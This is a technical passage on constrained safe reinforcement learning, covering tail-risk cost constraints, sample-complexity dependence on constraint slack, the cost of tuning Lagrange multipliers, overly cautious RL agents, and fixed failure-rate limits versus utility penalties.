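A limit on the average cost can allow a few episodes with very large costs. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues constrain a high quantile of the cost instead. Their algorithm collects the episode costs above the current average, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses, and takes a high quantile of that distribution. The average cost plus this quantile must stay below the limit, so the agent has to lower its average cost as the tail gets heavier.

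Tests of the method used simulated navigation and running tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and six training runs for each algorithm. The method's cost quickly fell below the limit and stayed there. Its returns were similar to those of constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm that limits the average cost, but CPO broke the limit in one of the tasks. Replacing the fitted safety margin with a constant one also kept the cost below the limit but lowered the return. In one task, ten samples were enough to fit the tail.

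The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Gao and colleagues prove that their quantile estimate has a lower variance than an ordinary one based on the same number of samples. But their estimate uses only costs above the average, so it needs a larger batch to get that many samples. If half of the costs are above the average and the constraint is on the 95th percentile, their estimate has about half the variance when both use the same number of samples, but only about 5% less when both start from the same batch.

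To get more samples, the algorithm reuses costs from earlier policies, multiplying each cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. This correction is suitable for estimating an average but can be misleading for a tail, because it changes the size of a cost when it should change how often that cost counts.

The method also needs costs that vary in size. Gao and colleagues report that the curve may fit poorly when extreme costs are close to normal ones. Like the other methods that fit a tail, it doesn't help on the short route, where the cost is 0 or 1.

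### The slack in the constraint

How many samples a constrained learner needs depends on the slack ζ, the distance between the limit and the average cost of the safest policy. Vaswani and colleagues studied learners with a generative model. If the learner may exceed the limit by up to ε, it needs about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, the same as a learner with no constraint. If it may not exceed the limit at all, it needs about

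SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²),

and they proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.99, the slack can be at most 100. At a slack of 1, the strict version needs 10,000 times as many samples as the relaxed one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) found the same dependence on 1/ζ² for long-run average reward.

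The learner needs the extra samples to maintain a safety margin. Because its cost estimates contain errors, it has to aim for a limit stricter by some Δ. This reduces its return by about λΔ, where λ is the multiplier at the best policy and can be as large as about 1/((1 − γ)ζ). To lose no more than ε, the learner has to keep Δ near ε(1 − γ)ζ and estimate the cost to that accuracy. Replacing ε with ε(1 − γ)ζ in the relaxed formula gives the strict one.

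In the example with a limit of 1 in 20,000, the long route never fails, so the slack is also 1 in 20,000. Suppose the agent aims for 1 in 25,000 by taking the short route on 40% of trips instead of 50%. This lowers its average return by 0.1 and keeps it within the limit as long as p is no more than 25% above its estimate. To be 95% confident of that, the agent needs to see about 70 catastrophes, which takes nearly 700,000 trips. If p and the limit were both ten times smaller, it would need ten times as many trips, but the general bound would grow by a factor of 100 because it covers problems in which the noise doesn't shrink with the slack.

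The relaxed version helps little when failures are rare. Exceeding a limit of 1 in 20,000 by 0.1 would mean failing on about one trip in ten, so the permitted violation must also be tiny. A limit of zero leaves no slack, and the strict bound becomes infinite, which is consistent with the 3/n rule.

### What tuning costs

Developers usually find a good setting by training several policies and comparing them. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs. In another task, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within one percentage point of this target. When a multiplier replaced the penalty, 15 of the same 20 values worked as its step size.

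Checking those two requirements takes almost no time, but each candidate policy needs its own risk estimate, which requires many test trips when failures are rare. For seven policies that each fail once in 10,000 trips, estimating the failure rates with a relative error of 10% would take 7 million test trips in total.

A developer who can't do this may pick the policy with the fewest failures in testing, but that policy may only have been lucky. Of 50 policies that each fail once in 10,000 episodes on average, about 18 will have no failures in a test of 10,000 episodes. If one of the 50 were ten times safer than the others, choosing at random among the policies with no failures would find it only about 5% of the time. Choosing the one with the highest return is worse, because a short-route policy with no failures in the test averages 10 and would be chosen over a long-route policy, which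 averages 9.

Testing many policies and selecting one that passes also makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. A policy that fails once in 10,000 trips has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trips without a failure. If 50 such policies take the test, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes. To reduce that chance to 5%, each policy would have to complete about 69,000 trips without a failure, or about 3.5 million in total. Choosing one candidate by some other measure and then testing only that one, on new trips, requires less testing.

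### Sensitivity and over-caution

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers on eight simulated robot tasks, then compared the best fixed value with ordinary and PID-controlled updates. This took 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 hours of processor time. The best multiplier varied with the task and the limit, and none of the three approaches was best throughout. The results for a robot that has to reach a series of goals show how much the limit matters:

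| Cost limit | Multiplier | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | fixed | 23.8 | 25.5 |
| 25 | ordinary updates | 22.8 | 25.5 |
| 25 | PID control | 24.7 | 30.8 |
| 10 | fixed | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| 10 | ordinary updates | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| 10 | PID control | 22.3 | 27.5 |

PID control kept the high return at the stricter limit only by exceeding that limit almost threefold. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID configuration, which had no rate-of-change term, so better tuning might help.

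Other experiments found similar sensitivity. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest fixed multiplier that still left agents with 75% of their unpenalised return ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library OmniSafe, warns that a high starting value or step size for the multiplier can lead to low rewards, while a low starting value or step size can lead to violations. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents balancing a pendulum had a violation budget of 0.01 but ended training with violations 43% of the time on average. The standard deviation between runs was 49 percentage points, so some runs must have been nearly free of violations while others had them almost constantly.

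Strict limits can also make agents too cautious to be useful. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trained a simulated robot hand to handle a pen, using CPO. Lower cost limits reduced failures, but at a limit of 0.01 the hand learned not to move. The paper attributes this to heavy penalties early in training, which discouraged the agent from exploring further. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found similar inaction in a version of the Guarded Maze where the long path has a small, permitted cost. When the guard appeared rarely enough, the risk-averse agent took neither path, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long one.

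In the comparison by Tomilin and colleagues, the ordinary multiplier was the most reliable way to stay within the limit, but it earned the highest reward among safe methods in only 2 of 24 cases. On the hardest version of a walking task, agents trained with the constraint from the start left much of their permitted cost unused, while agents that first learned to walk without any constraint made better use of it. With the ordinary multiplier, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

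Such comparisons need many training runs. With two runs per method, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side; with five runs, it extended 22%. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, so the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from twenty. Settings unrelated to safety also affected the rankings. On a task where the agent pushes a block, reducing the permitted size of policy updates raised the rewards of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of the previous leader.

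Most of these experiments have frequent costs, with a typical limit of 25 per episode, so they are better evidence about tuning than about catastrophes. Some recent tests use sparser costs. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* uses recorded highway driving and robot-arm movements in which each episode ends at the first violation and has a single label of 0 or 1. The label doesn't show which earlier decisions led to the violation. *BCPPO* (2026) adds occasional cost spikes to a small cost for every action, so a policy can meet its average limit and still have very high costs in its worst episodes. However, it evaluates each trained policy on only 20 episodes, so its figure for the worst 5% is the single worst episode. An event that occurs in 1 episode in 1,000 would be missing from 98% of such evaluations.

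### A fixed limit or a single utility function

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a non-negotiable requirement should be a constraint with a stated limit. A limit of 1 failure in 10,000 means the same thing for every task and network, whereas a penalty of 9,990 cannot be interpreted without knowing p and the scale of the rewards. Outsiders can check whether a system meets a limit, and a developer who relaxes it has to do so openly. Lowering a penalty has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem justifies.

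The alternative is a single utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome, and the agent maximises the average value. If a catastrophe is as bad as losing 1,000 units of return, the developer can set the penalty to 1,000 whatever p is. The agent then takes the short route when p is 1 in 10,000 and the long route when p is 1 in 1,000, as it should. The penalties in the first table depend on p only because the developer chooses them to produce a particular decision.

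A utility function also applies the same penalty to a catastrophe in every task, unlike a limit on the probability of catastrophe. With a limit of 1 in 20,000, the agent takes the short route on half of its trips and gains 1 unit on each. If an ordinary short trip returned 9.01 instead of 10, the agent would still take it just as often, but would gain only 0.01. The penalty implied by the limit, at which the two routes are equally good, would fall from 9,990 to about 91. A developer with several such tasks could prevent more catastrophes for the same total loss of reward by using one penalty for all of them.

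Someone has to choose the penalty for a catastrophe, and people may agree on an acceptable failure rate more easily than on what a death is worth. A regulator who sets a limit on the failure rate can also set a standard of evidence, such as 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The short route would need a record of at least 30,000 trips to pass that test. An agent that maximises utility and estimates the failure rate by counting failures has no such safeguard. After a few trips without a failure, its estimate is zero, so it takes the short route however large the penalty is.
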